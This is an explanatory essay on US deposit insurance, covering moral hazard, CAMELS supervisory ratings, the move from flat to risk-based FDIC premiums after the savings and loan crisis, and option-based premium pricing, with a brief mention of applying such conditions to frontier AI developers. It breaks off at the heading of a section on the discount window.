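# Risk-based deposit insurance premiums and supervisory ratings as conditions for state support, and their application to AI developers

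## Deposit insurance, bank ratings and public backstops

Deposit insurance is a government promise to repay a bank's customers, up to a limit, if the bank cannot. It is the most familiar public backstop, meaning state protection that a firm can fall back on. Others include emergency loans from the central bank, guarantees and public capital. In the United States, government examiners inspect and grade banks, and the grades partly determine what a bank pays for its insurance and what help it can get when it is in trouble.

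### How a bank fails

Take a very small bank with $100 of assets.

| Assets | | Liabilities and capital | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10 | Deposits | $92 |
| Government bonds | $20 | Capital | $8 |
| Loans | $70 | | |
| Total | $100 | Total | $100 |

Depositors supplied $92 of the money and can ask for it back at any time. The remaining $8 belongs to the owners. This difference between what a bank owns and what it owes is its capital, and losses reduce it first.

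Suppose borrowers default and $9 of the loans become worthless. The bank now has assets worth $91 and still owes $92. It is insolvent, meaning it could not repay every depositor even if it had years to do so.

The same bank can also fail even if no borrower defaults. Suppose a rumour spreads and depositors ask for $50 in one day. The bank pays out its $10 of cash and sells its bonds for $20, but it must sell loans to raise the other $20. A buyer who has no time to check the borrowers will pay perhaps $2 for every $3 of loans, so the bank has to sell $30 of them. That leaves it with $40 of loans against $42 of deposits. This bank run has made a sound bank insolvent. Depositors who withdraw early are paid in full and the rest bear the shortfall, so even a customer who thinks the bank is healthy has good reason to withdraw if others seem about to.

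Bank losses and runs often come together. When market interest rates rise, for example, older bonds that pay less interest lose value. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.44% at the end of June 2026 to 5.29% at the end of September, and paper losses on the securities that US banks held reached $486 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized* (2026). At those yields, a new ten-year bond that cost $100 in June would have sold for about $93.50 three months later. A bank that can wait ten years gets its $100 back, but a bank in the middle of a run has to sell at a loss. Depositors who know this may run sooner.

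### What the state provides

Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to run on a bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each category of account ownership. When a bank fails, the FDIC usually pays on the next business day, either through a new account at another insured bank or by cheque, according to its *Deposit Insurance FAQs*. Speed matters because customers who expect to wait months for their money might still run.

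Depositors with balances above the insurance limit still have a reason to run. This applies mostly to businesses, which may keep a whole payroll in one account. Bills that members of Congress introduced in March 2026 would raise the limit to $5 million for everyday payment accounts that pay no interest at certain banks and credit unions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Lawmakers introduce deposit insurance reform bills* (2026).

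Banks fund the insurance by paying the FDIC premiums, which US law calls assessments, into the Deposit Insurance Fund. The fund's balance was $157.4 billion at the end of March 2026, or 1.43% of insured deposits (FDIC, 2026). Assessments had brought in $3.1 billion during the quarter and interest another $1.2 billion. A fund of that size can cover many failures because the FDIC also collects the failed bank's remaining assets. In the first example above, with $91 of assets against $92 of insured deposits, the failure would cost the fund about $1 plus expenses, provided the assets sold for their full value.

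Emergency lending gives a bank cash to pay depositors during a run. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lends to banks against collateral through a standing facility called the discount window. The bank in the second example could pledge its loans there, borrow the missing $20 and pay its depositors without selling anything at a discount. But borrowing adds no capital, so the bank that lost $9 on bad loans would stay $1 short however much it borrowed. In a panic, it can be very hard to tell which of these two banks is asking for the money.

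If a bank really has lost its capital, the state can close it or put in new capital. If the government bought $9 of shares in the bank with $91 of assets and $92 of debt, the bank would again have $100 of assets. Taxpayers would then be part-owners and bear further losses.

### Moral hazard

This protection creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose the FDIC insures all $92 of the small bank's deposits, which earn no interest. The owners can invest the bank's $100 in one of two ways. A safe investment returns a certain $102. A gamble returns $120 half the time and $70 the other half, an average of $95, so anyone investing only their own money would turn it down.

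| | Investment returns | Depositors get | Owners get | FDIC pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe investment | $102 | $92 | $10 | $0 |
| Gamble succeeds | $120 | $92 | $28 | $0 |
| Gamble fails | $70 | $92 | $0 | $22 |
| Gamble, on average | $95 | $92 | $14 | $11 |

Shareholders do not have to cover a company's debts, so they can lose no more than their stake. They keep the whole gain if the gamble succeeds and pass most of the loss to the insurer if it fails. The gamble returns $7 less than the safe investment on average, yet shareholders come out $4 ahead by choosing it. Depositors without insurance would stand to lose $22 and might demand higher interest or move their money, but insured depositors have no reason to check how the bank invests.

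More capital makes the gamble less attractive to the owners. If they had put in $30 and depositors only $70, the owners would bear the entire loss. The safe investment would leave them with $32 and the gamble, on average, with $25. With these numbers, the gamble stops being attractive once capital reaches $16. If earlier losses had instead used up the capital and the bank owed depositors the full $100, the safe investment would leave the owners with $2 and the gamble with an average of $10. A bank close to failure has the most to gain from gambling, which is a large part of why supervisors watch capital so closely.

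Real bankers could also lose their jobs, reputations and future profits, which gives them reason not to take the gamble. The example shows a temptation that not every insured bank will necessarily give in to.

### Who grades the banks, and how

The government can respond to this temptation only if it can see what a bank is doing. Three federal agencies examine US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC supervises those that have not. The FDIC also insures nearly all banks. State regulators share supervision of the banks they charter.

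The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) coordinates them. Congress created it in 1978 to set uniform principles for examinations. Its six voting members come from the three agencies, the federal consumer finance and credit union regulators, and a committee of state supervisors (FFIEC, 2026). The council can recommend a rating system, but an agency's examiners use it only once that agency adopts it. When the council finished a revision on 4 December 2026, OCC examiners kept using the older version until the OCC could take its own action, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

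That older version is the FFIEC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996), usually called CAMELS after its six components. The FFIEC introduced the first five in 1979 and added the sixth in 1996.

| Component | What examiners look at |
|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | Whether capital is enough for the risks the bank runs, and whether it could raise more |
| Asset quality | How likely loans and investments are to go bad, and how much the bank has set aside for that |
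| Management | How well the board and managers identify and control risk, including audits and compliance with the law |
| Earnings | The level and quality of profits |
| Liquidity | Whether the bank could meet withdrawals and other payments |
| Sensitivity to market risk | How much changes in interest rates, exchange rates and other prices could hurt earnings or capital |

Most of these correspond to something in the small bank's story. Bad loans show up under asset quality and then under capital. Having too little cash to meet a run comes under liquidity, and holding bonds that lose value when interest rates rise comes under sensitivity to market risk.

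Examiners grade each component from 1, the best, to 5, and give the bank a composite rating on the same scale. They decide how much each component should count at the particular bank rather than averaging the components, and the 1996 text gives management "special consideration". A bank with a composite of 2 should generally have no component worse than a 3. So a bank with five 2s and one 4 would normally get a composite of 3, although its components average about 2.3.

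Assigning these ratings takes a good deal of judgment. Some bankers and other commenters on the 1996 draft complained that the factors were subjective. The FFIEC replied that "subjectivity and judgment cannot be eliminated" but that experienced examiners could apply the factors reasonably. It also had examiners test the new system in 185 examinations, and they found few significant differences between the old ratings and the new. This is some evidence that the revision did not change ratings much, but it does not show that two examiners would give the same bank the same rating.

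A bank with a composite rating of 1 or 2 is sound, and supervisors largely leave it to fix its own weaknesses. A bank rated 3 worries supervisors because it is less able to withstand a downturn and its managers may be unable or unwilling to fix its problems promptly. It gets closer supervision and possibly formal enforcement, though failure still appears unlikely. A bank rated 4 has serious financial or managerial problems that nobody is resolving satisfactorily, and the agency will usually take formal enforcement action. The FFIEC calls failure at this rating a distinct possibility and regards the bank as a risk to the insurance fund. A bank rated 5 needs immediate outside help to survive, and failure is highly probable.

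The FDIC counts every bank rated 4 or 5 as a "problem bank". There were 54 at the end of March 2026, or 1.3% of all banks, and the FDIC considers 1 to 2% normal outside a crisis. EconoTimes reported that the number had fallen to 39 of 4,205 insured institutions by the third quarter, or slightly under 1%.

The FDIC publishes the number of problem banks but not their names. Supervisors disclose a bank's ratings to its board and senior managers but not to the public, because news of a downgrade could start a run. This secrecy also denies large depositors and investors what may be the best information about a badly run bank. They might otherwise use it to put pressure on the bank, so most of the pressure has to come from supervisors.

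Bergin and Stiroh (2021), cited in an FFIEC proposal in the Federal Register (2026), describe three ways supervisory ratings affect banks. Supervisors use them to communicate their view to the bank, a poor rating can bring legal restrictions, and the prospect of a better or worse rating gives managers an incentive. That incentive depends heavily on the consequences the state attaches to the rating.

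### Gates and prices

The state can tie its support to a grade in two ways. It can set a gate, granting or refusing support according to a rating, a ratio or a test result. The Federal Reserve, for example, offers discount window loans on easy terms only to banks it considers sound. The state can also charge a price that rises with risk, as the FDIC does when it charges riskier banks a higher assessment. The FDIC states its rates in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so one basis point on $10 billion is $1 million a year.

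Either a gate or a price could stop the small bank's gamble. With a gate, the FDIC could refuse to insure any bank with less than $16 of capital for every $100 of assets. With a price, it could charge the owners $11 in advance for choosing the gamble, which equals the FDIC's average loss from it, and nothing for the safe investment. The owners would then expect $3 from the gamble and $10 from the safe investment. Any charge above $4 would be enough to change their minds. If the charge were only $3, they would still gamble, and the FDIC would lose $8 on average after collecting it. Charging the same amount for both investments would not change the owners' choice, because they would still expect $4 more from the gamble.

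A gate is easier to run, because officials need only decide which side of a line a bank is on. But a bank just inside the line gets full protection and has little reason to improve further. A bank just outside gets none, and refusing to help it may cause the failure that the backstop exists to prevent. Officials who foresee that will be tempted to help anyway, and if bankers expect them to, the gate gives banks much less reason to qualify.

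Risk-based premiums have no such cutoff, so a bank at any level of risk can save money by becoming safer. But someone has to estimate the likelihood and size of a loss before the bank takes the risk. Premiums also rise when the bank is weakest. And under pricing alone, any bank that pays is covered, which is acceptable only if the insurer could bear the loss. US bank regulators use both premiums and rating cutoffs, often based on the same CAMELS rating.

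People now ask whether either method could work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They ask because a developer that expects the state to bear part of the harm from an accident has much the same reason to gamble as the owners of the small bank. Since 2024 there have been proposals to make public computing power, government contracts or legal protection for these companies depend on audited safety conduct. Such a condition can work only if auditors can judge that conduct well enough to decide who qualifies for support or how much to charge for it.

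## 1933 to 1991: one premium rate for every bank

For almost sixty years the FDIC charged every bank the same premium rate. From 1935 the law set it at one-twelfth of one percent of a bank's deposits a year, or about 8.3 basis points. A bank with $100 million of deposits owed $83,333 a year whether it held government bonds or lent everything to property speculators. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the law required a uniform rate. The FDIC therefore could not charge more to a bank it thought likely to fail.

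### How Congress settled on a flat rate

An average of more than 600 US banks failed each year between 1921 and 1929, and about 4,000 suspended operations in 1933. Several states had run their own deposit insurance schemes, all of which had collapsed by early 1930. According to the FDIC's brief history of deposit insurance, opponents of a federal scheme pointed to this record and warned that insurance would remove the penalties for bad management. The president of the American Bankers Association called the idea "unsound, unscientific and dangerous".

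Congress first planned to pass all the insurer's losses on to the banks, with no upper limit. Bankers objected, and by 1935 the FDIC also wanted to charge less, because banks were still weak and a heavy premium would have reduced the earnings they needed to rebuild their capital. The FDIC's chairman, Leo Crowley, proposed a rate below what past losses would have justified. To compensate, he asked for stricter entry standards for new banks and more power over existing ones. His plan relied on supervision to control risk and used the premium only to raise money. The Banking Act of 1935 largely followed it, according to the FDIC's history of its first fifty years.

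The single rate worked well for a long time. No more than nine insured banks failed in any year of the 1950s and 1960s. The fund had passed $1.2 billion by 1950, and bankers complained that they were paying too much. Congress kept the rate but gave them a rebate. Each year the FDIC subtracted its expenses and losses from the assessments it had collected, kept 40% of the remainder and credited 60% to the banks. If banks paid $100 million and expenses and losses came to $10 million, they got back $54 million. According to the FDIC, rebates cut the effective rate to less than half the legal rate in every year but one from 1950 to 1980.

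The rebate gave banks a shared interest in avoiding failures, since every extra $10 million of losses cut their combined rebates by $6 million. But a bank that took a large gamble bore only a small share of that reduction, and none of it if the bank failed.

The ratings that the FFIEC introduced in 1979 did not affect premiums, so a bank rated 5 paid the same rate as a bank rated 1. Officials and members of Congress discussed risk-based premiums throughout the 1980s, but the FDIC had no legal authority to charge them.

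At the flat rate, the small bank with $92 of deposits would have paid just under 8 cents whether or not its owners chose the gamble, which costs the FDIC $11 on average. A neighbouring bank that always invested safely would have paid the same 8 cents for insurance it would never use, helping to cover the gambler's losses. Economists call this a cross-subsidy. It can go unnoticed for decades because, as an article in Tax Notes pointed out around 1990, a healthy fund shows only that premiums have covered losses on average.

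### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took deposits and lent the money as long-term mortgages, mostly at fixed interest rates. A separate federal body, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), insured about 4,000 of them in 1980. It ran its insurance much as the FDIC did, according to *Deposit Insurance* (Pennacchi, 2009).

Interest rates rose sharply at the start of the 1980s. Thrifts had to pay savers more while their old mortgages earned the same, and the industry lost $8.7 billion in 1981 and 1982. Its tangible capital, which excludes assets such as goodwill that can't be sold separately, fell from 5.3% of assets to 0.5%. The table uses figures from the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*.

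| Year | Thrifts that failed | Estimated cost ($ billion) | Thrifts with negative tangible capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 11 | 0.2 | 43 |
| 1981 | 34 | 1.9 | 112 |
| 1982 | 73 | 1.5 | 415 |
| 1983 | 51 | 0.4 | 515 |
| 1984 | 26 | 0.9 | 695 |
| 1985 | 54 | 7.4 | 705 |
| 1986 | 65 | 9.1 | 672 |
| 1987 | 59 | 5.7 | 672 |
| 1988 | 190 | 46.7 | 508 |

Regulators closed only 26 thrifts in 1984, when almost 700 were insolvent by this measure. They had little money to close more. A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the FSLIC had only $6.3 billion. Many officials also believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear once interest rates fell.

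So the thrifts' regulator let them stay open and relaxed the rules that showed they were in trouble. It cut the capital requirement from 5% of insured accounts to 3% and loosened its rules on goodwill. If a failed thrift owed savers $100,000 and held a mortgage that higher interest rates had reduced in value to $80,000, a healthy thrift that took it over could record the $20,000 difference as an asset, called goodwill, and write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the capital that thrifts reported under the regulator's rules.

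Congress meanwhile allowed thrifts to make riskier loans and raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. The rules let new owners who put up $2 million hold $1.3 billion of assets by the end of the first year, or 15 cents of capital for every $100 of assets. Thrifts could attract insured deposits from anywhere in the country by offering high interest. The industry's assets grew by 56% in the three years to the end of 1985, more than twice as fast as those of banks. Much of the new money went into property development, and property prices later collapsed in several regions. David Pyle, writing in the San Francisco Fed's economic review, was among those who argued in the mid-1980s that deregulation had given insured institutions more ways to exploit a premium that ignored risk.

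The savings and loan crisis cost about $160 billion in total, the US General Accounting Office estimated. According to Econlib, taxpayers had directly paid $124 billion by the end of 2004, and healthy thrifts and banks had paid roughly another $30 billion. Curry and Shibut noted in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* that other figures, from under $100 billion to $500 billion, circulated for years.

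I is fair to ask how much of this a better premium would have prevented.

The first losses came from rising interest rates, which hurt cautious thrifts as much as reckless ones. Supervision was also poor. Thrift examiners earned $24,775 on average in 1984, against $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and until 1987 they could not force a thrift to set money aside promptly for bad loans. A risk-based premium would have made fast growth with little capital more expensive. It could not have rescued the thrifts that were already insolvent, which had no money to pay it and needed to be closed.

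The crisis also showed that an industry will not always pay for its own failures. Surviving institutions argued that they should not have to cover losses caused by others' imprudence, and in 1989 Congress agreed that taxpayers should help pay. The same law abolished the FSLIC, moved thrift insurance to the FDIC and ordered a study of risk-based premiums. The FDIC recommended them in December 1990, and a 1991 law required them.

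### Deposit insurance as an option

Economists already had a way to calculate what the insurance should cost. *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (Merton, 1977) treated it as a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price. Someone with the right to sell a share for $95 gains nothing from it if the share trades at $100, but gains $15 if it falls to $80.

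The owners of an insured bank with $95 of deposits are in much the same position. If the bank's assets are worth $100 at the end of the year, it can repay its depositors. If they are worth $80, the owners give up the bank, and the insurer takes the assets and pays depositors $95, losing $15, the same amount the seller of the option would lose. The fair premium is therefore the price of a put option on the bank's assets, and a standard formula for option prices had existed since 1973.

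For each dollar of deposits, the fair premium g is

g = Φ(h2) − Φ(h1)/d

where h1 = (ln d − s²/2)/s and h2 = h1 + s.

Here d is deposits divided by assets, and s is the volatility of the assets, meaning how widely their value tends to vary over the year. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable, which follows a bell curve, falls below x. The first term is the value of what the insurer would pay depositors if the bank failed, and the second is the value of the assets the insurer would receive in return.

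A bank with $95 of deposits for every $100 of assets has d = 0.95. If volatility is 3%, h1 is −1.725 and h2 is −1.695. The first term is then 0.04506 and the second is 0.04229/0.95, or 0.04451, so the difference is 0.00055, a premium of about 5.5 basis points. Doubling the volatility to 6% changes the two terms to 0.2047 and 0.1980 and raises the premium to about 67 basis points, so the insurance costs about twelve times as much to provide.

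At the old flat rate of 8.3 basis points, the first bank would have paid somewhat too much and the second about an eighth of the fair price. The formula gives these premiums for other levels of capital:

| Deposits per $100 of assets | Fair premium at 3% volatility (basis points) | Fair premium at 6% volatility (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | under 0.1 | 10 |
| $95 | 5.5 | 67 |
| $105 | 483 | 545 |

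Another $5 of capital cuts the riskier bank's fair premium from 67 basis points to 10. The insolvent thrift in the bottom row has a fair premium of about $5 to $6 a year on $105 of deposits, mostly because its assets are already worth $5 less than its deposits.

The calculation assumes that volatility is known and constant, that every deposit is insured, and that the insurer inspects the bank at the end of the year and closes it at once if it is insolvent. The FSLIC often left insolvent thrifts open for years, which made its guarantee worth more to their owners than a one-year option. The method is still in use, and the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* applies it to digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value.

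### Whether an insurer can charge a fair price

The formula requires the bank's volatility, which its managers know far better than the insurer does. If the insurer asked banks for this figure, the riskier of the two banks with $95 of deposits could save about 60 basis points by reporting the other's lower volatility.

An insurer might try to make banks reveal their risk by letting them choose between holding a lot of capital for a low premium and holding little for a high one, in the hope that only safe banks would choose the first. *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* (Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor, 1992) showed that such a scheme cannot produce fair prices in a competitive, deregulated market unless the state subsidises deposits or the insurer is less risk-averse than anyone else in the economy.

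However, a risky bank will also choose the low premium unless holding the extra capital makes its owners worse off. If competition has removed all profit from taking deposits and the premium is fair, the owners have no reason to prefer deposits to their own capital, so they lose nothing by accepting the capital requirement. A subsidy would give them a reason to prefer deposits, but the insurance would then no longer be fairly priced.

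In *Fair pricing of deposit insurance* (1995, final version 1998), Freixas and Rochet questioned the assumption that banks gain nothing from managing deposits. If banks have a real economic reason to manage them, the insurer has something to bargain with and fair pricing becomes possible. Yet they concluded that fair pricing is never desirable when banks know more about their risk than the insurer does. To keep risky banks from taking the low premium, the insurer must attach conditions to it, and safe banks must meet those conditions too. Some deliberate mispricing can do less harm to society than conditions strict enough to separate safe banks from risky ones perfectly.

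Both papers are about premiums that are exactly fair to every bank. A rough risk-based premium could still be better than a flat one, even if some banks paid too much and others too little.

An insurer will misjudge some banks even if nobody lies to it. Flannery's *Pricing deposit insurance when the insurer measures risk with error* (1989), which appeared as a journal article in 1991, addresses this problem. According to Pennacchi, its theory implies that good regulation needs both capital standards and well-chosen premiums. Merton's formula helps to show why, because capital makes errors in the premium less expensive. Suppose the insurer cannot tell the 3% bank from the 6% bank and charges both as if their volatility were 4.5%. If each has $95 of deposits, each pays about 29 basis points, which is 38 less than the riskier bank should pay. If each had only $90 of deposits, the same mistake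 would undercharge the riskier bank by less than 9 basis points.

Risk-based premiums also face a political obstacle. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, whom Pennacchi quotes, doubted that a government could charge banks in Texas more than banks in Idaho without facing complaints of unfairness. Investors routinely charge some banks more than others. If a bank has to pay 6% on an uninsured five-year note while the government pays 4%, the market's price for insuring that note is about 2% a year. An insurer could copy that price, but the price would be too low if investors expected the state to rescue the bank.

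### Banks that fail together

Bank failures come in clusters, whereas car accidents happen at a fairly steady rate. A car insurer can therefore charge its average expected loss plus expenses. A deposit insurer that did the same would make small profits in most years and very large losses in a few, usually during recessions, when money is hardest to raise. A private insurer would want extra payment for taking on that risk.

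An actuarially fair premium equals the expected loss, so it does not include this payment. In *Deposit insurance, bank regulation, and financial system risks*, Pennacchi (2006) used a model to show that banks charged such a premium still have an incentive to take too much systematic risk, which is risk tied to the whole economy.

Merton's formula prices insurance for the bank with $95 of deposits and 6% volatility at 67 basis points, which includes payment for systematic risk. If the bank's assets earn on average one percentage point a year more than government bonds, the insurer's average loss is only about 49 basis points. If the bank switches to loans that have the same volatility but are more exposed to recessions and earn two points more than government bonds, the average loss falls to about 36. The higher return makes failure less common, but when the bank does fail, it is more likely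 to be in a deep recession. An insurer that charged the average loss would reward the switch with a lower premium.

A government may need less compensation than a private insurer because it can borrow in a recession and spread the loss over many taxpayers. That may justify a lower price, but banks would still have a reason to fund themselves with cheap insured deposits and to choose loans that go bad in recessions.

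The insurer also recovers less when banks fail together. Suppose two banks each have $100 of insured deposits and a 10% chance of failing. If one fails alone, the other buys its assets for $90. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders, who know less about running a bank and pay $60. The insurer's average loss per bank is $1.30 if the failures are independent. If the banks have made the same loans and always fail together, it is $4, even though each bank's chance of failing is still 10%. A very large bank can cost the insurer just as much when it fails alone, because no other bank can afford to buy it.

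Even a premium of $4 might not persuade the banks to make different loans. A government may let one bank fail but rescue the owners if both are in trouble, which gives each bank a reason to copy the other. But a bank that survives alone can buy its rival's assets cheaply, which gives it a reason to lend differently. If the expected rescue is worth more than the chance to buy those assets, the premium for making the same loans has to be more than $4. To set that premium, the insurer would have to know how similar the banks' loans are and what the government would do in a crisis.

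## 1991 to 2006: capital and ratings begin to decide access

The savings and loan crisis showed how expensive it was to let insolvent institutions stay open. Congress responded in December 1991 with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, which gave regulators much less freedom to delay action. The act restricted banks as their capital fell, limited the Federal Reserve's lending to weak banks and ordered the FDIC to charge premiums according to risk. When a bank failed, the FDIC had to choose the cheapest way to deal with it.

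### Prompt corrective action

The capital rules in the 1991 Act, called prompt corrective action, sort banks into five categories and impose more restrictions on each lower category.

Three ratios largely decide the category. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. The other two divide Tier 1 capital and total capital by risk-weighted assets, which give safer assets less weight. Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money. Total capital also includes items such as long-term debt that the bank repays only after its depositors. In the early 1990s, risk-weighted assets excluded cash and US government bonds, and included most home mortgages at half their value and ordinary business loans at full value.

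| Category in 1992 | Total capital to risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital to risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | below 8% | below 4% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | below 6% | below 3% | below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | |

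A bank had to pass all three tests to count as well or adequately capitalised. Garnett and colleagues record one exception, which was that a bank with the best examination rating needed a leverage ratio of only 3% to count as adequately capitalised.

The small bank with $100 of assets shows how quickly a bank can fall through these levels. Suppose its $8 of capital is all Tier 1. Its risk-weighted assets are its $70 of ordinary loans. Each dollar of bad loans reduces both its capital and its risk-weighted assets.

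| Loan losses | Capital left | Leverage ratio | Capital to risk-weighted assets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $8 | 8.0% | 11.4% | Well capitalised |
| $2 | $6 | 6.1% | 8.8% | Adequately capitalised |
| $4 | $4 | 4.2% | 6.1% | Undercapitalised |
| $5 | $3 | 3.2% | 4.6% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| $7 | $1 | 1.1% | 1.6% | Critically undercapitalised |

An undercapitalised bank has to give its regulator a plan for restoring its capital. It generally can't pay dividends, and it needs permission to open branches or buy other firms. If it becomes significantly undercapitalised, the regulator must normally do more, such as making it sell new shares, capping the interest it offers depositors or replacing its managers. If it becomes critically undercapitalised, the regulator must take control away from the owners within 90 days by putting the bank into receivership or conservatorship,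 unless the FDIC agrees to another course.

This timetable is meant to close a bank while it still has some capital. After $7 of losses, the small bank has $93 of assets and owes depositors $92, so the FDIC could close it at almost no cost if the assets sold for their recorded value.

But the recorded value may be wrong. If the small bank had made $7 of bad loans and reported only $2, it would still count as adequately capitalised. A troubled bank has an incentive to delay recognising losses. Capital ratios therefore work best alongside examiners' checks of the loans themselves, and the FDIC used both to design its new premiums.

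### The nine-cell matrix

The 1991 Act required the FDIC to consider what kinds of assets and liabilities a bank had, how concentrated they were and how much the insurance fund might lose. It left the formula to the FDIC, which introduced a transitional system in 1993 and made it permanent, almost unchanged, in 1994.

The FDIC sorted banks into three capital groups, combining all the undercapitalised categories into one, and into three supervisory groups, A, B and C. According to the FDIC's *Assessments* (2006), the composite CAMELS rating usually decided a bank's supervisory group, though the FDIC could consider other information.

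The table gives the annual premium in basis points for 1993 to 1995. The brackets show the percentage of banks in each cell that failed within five years, which Garnett and colleagues report from FDIC data for 1985 to 2000. For the years before 1993, the FDIC worked out which cell each bank would have been in.

| | A: rated 1 or 2 | B: rated 3 | C: rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 23 (0.77%) | 26 (2.67%) | 29 (6.78%) |
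| Adequately capitalised | 26 (2.03%) | 29 (5.51%) | 30 (14.43%) |
| Less than adequately capitalised | 29 (2.30%) | 30 (7.10%) | 31 (28.84%) |

A sound bank with $100 million of domestic deposits, well capitalised and rated 2, pays 23 basis points, or $230,000 a year. A weak bank with the same deposits, adequately capitalised and rated 4, pays 30 basis points, or $300,000.

The weak bank pays 30% more, but banks in its cell failed about 19 times as often. If a failure costs the fund 15% of the bank's deposits, and the five-year failure rates are spread evenly over the five years, the fund's average loss would be about $23,000 a year for the sound bank and $433,000 for the weak one. On these assumptions, the sound bank pays ten times its expected cost to the fund, and the weak bank pays about two-thirds.

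Although the matrix ranked banks well by risk, the FDIC deliberately did not charge them in proportion to that risk. The crisis had run down the insurance fund, and the FDIC had to collect premiums averaging 23 basis points until the fund reached 1.25% of insured deposits. Most banks were in the top-left cell, so most of the money had to come from them. The FDIC also feared that a premium high enough to reflect the risk of the weakest banks would help cause them to fail. It saw the narrow range of rates as a first step away from the flat premium.

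Garnett and colleagues also explain why the FDIC based premiums on both capital and examiners' ratings. Some bankers wanted premiums to depend only on published figures. The FDIC replied that examiners, who were in regular contact with banks, learned things that financial reports did not show. It did not want to rely on ratings alone, however. Because capital counted separately, a weak bank that raised capital could move up a row and pay a lower premium at once, without having to persuade an examiner that it had improved.

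The FDIC also considered a separate, cheaper class for the very safest banks, since a single rate for most of the industry gave those banks little reason to become safer. Most of the 108 letters it received on the subject were in favor, but their writers disagreed about which banks should qualify. Any discount would also have meant charging other banks more, and the FDIC dropped the idea.

### Ten years without a premium

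The fund for banks reached 1.25% of insured deposits in 1995, and the FDIC began cutting rates. The Deposit Insurance Funds Act of 1996 then prohibited it from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks while the fund was at or above that level. Thrifts had a separate fund that recovered more slowly, so for a time they paid more than banks for the same insurance and had a reason to move their deposits to the cheaper fund. Congress closed the gap by making thrifts pay a one-time charge of 65.7 basis points, or $657,000 on $100 million of deposits.

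From October 1996 to the end of 2006 both banks and thrifts generally paid these rates, again in basis points:

| | A: rated 1 or 2 | B: rated 3 | C: rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Adequately capitalised | 3 | 10 | 24 |
| Less than adequately capitalised | 10 | 24 | 27 |

About 95% of institutions were in the top-left cell and paid nothing for deposit insurance. They still paid a small uniform charge towards the interest on bonds that the government had issued to support the old thrift insurer.

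The weak bank now had a stronger incentive to improve. It paid $240,000 a year, and improving its rating to 3 would have saved it $140,000, compared with $10,000 under the 1993 rates.

The sound bank had no such incentive, because it paid nothing however much risk it took within its cell. A bank that holds only home mortgages is well capitalised with $90 of deposits for every $100 of assets. It is still well capitalised with $95, because its $5 of capital is 5% of its assets and 10% of its risk-weighted assets. If the assets' value has a volatility of 6%, Merton's option formula puts the fair premium at about 10 basis points with $90 of deposits and 67 with $95. The FDIC would have charged nothing in either case, as long as examiners kept the bank's rating at 1 or 2.

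Banks could also add insured deposits without paying premiums. In 2005 the FDIC's chairman, Donald Powell, told Congress that more than 1,100 new banks had never paid a premium on their $262 billion of insured deposits. The fund needed about $3.3 billion to hold 1.25% against those deposits, and all of it had come from older banks' payments or the interest on them. Powell complained that established, slow-growing banks were subsidising new and fast-growing ones.

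The FDIC could have distinguished many of the banks in the top cell by risk, but the law stopped it from charging them different rates. When it examined small banks in this cell in 2006, it found minimal risk of a downgrade to 3 or worse in only the safest 40 to 50%, and the risk rose distinguishably among the rest. The zero rate can still be defended on the ground that these banks were very safe on average, since the rough calculation above gives an average cost of only about 2 basis points and few banks failed in the years before 2006. It is harder to say how much extra risk banks took because the FDIC could not charge them differently.

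Congress lifted the ban in February 2006 and gave established institutions one-time credits totaling about $4.7 billion for their past contributions. From 2007, the FDIC charged every bank a premium and used formulas to set rates within the safest group.

### Why Congress limited emergency loans

A loan from the Federal Reserve can make a bank failure more expensive for the FDIC. Suppose a bank has $80 of assets and owes depositors $92, of which $60 is insured. If the regulator closes it at once, the depositors share the $12 loss in proportion to their deposits. The FDIC, standing in for the insured depositors, loses about $7.80, and the uninsured depositors lose about $4.20.

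Now suppose the Federal Reserve first lends the bank $32 against good collateral, and the uninsured depositors withdraw their money. When the bank closes, the Federal Reserve recovers its $32 from the collateral. That leaves $48 of assets to cover $60 of insured deposits, so the FDIC bears the whole $12 loss.

The 1991 Act made such loans harder to sustain. Under the rules as the Federal Reserve restated them in the Federal Register in 2002, an undercapitalised bank can generally have discount window loans outstanding for no more than 60 days in any 120. A bank with a composite rating of 5 counts as undercapitalised for this purpose, whatever its capital. The limit can be relaxed if a senior regulator certifies in writing that the bank is viable.

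A critically undercapitalised bank can normally borrow from its regional Federal Reserve Bank for only five days. The Reserve Bank can lend for longer after consulting the Federal Reserve Board, but the Board may then owe the FDIC compensation if the loan increases the cost of the bank's failure. By 2002 the Board had never had to pay any.

### The new discount window

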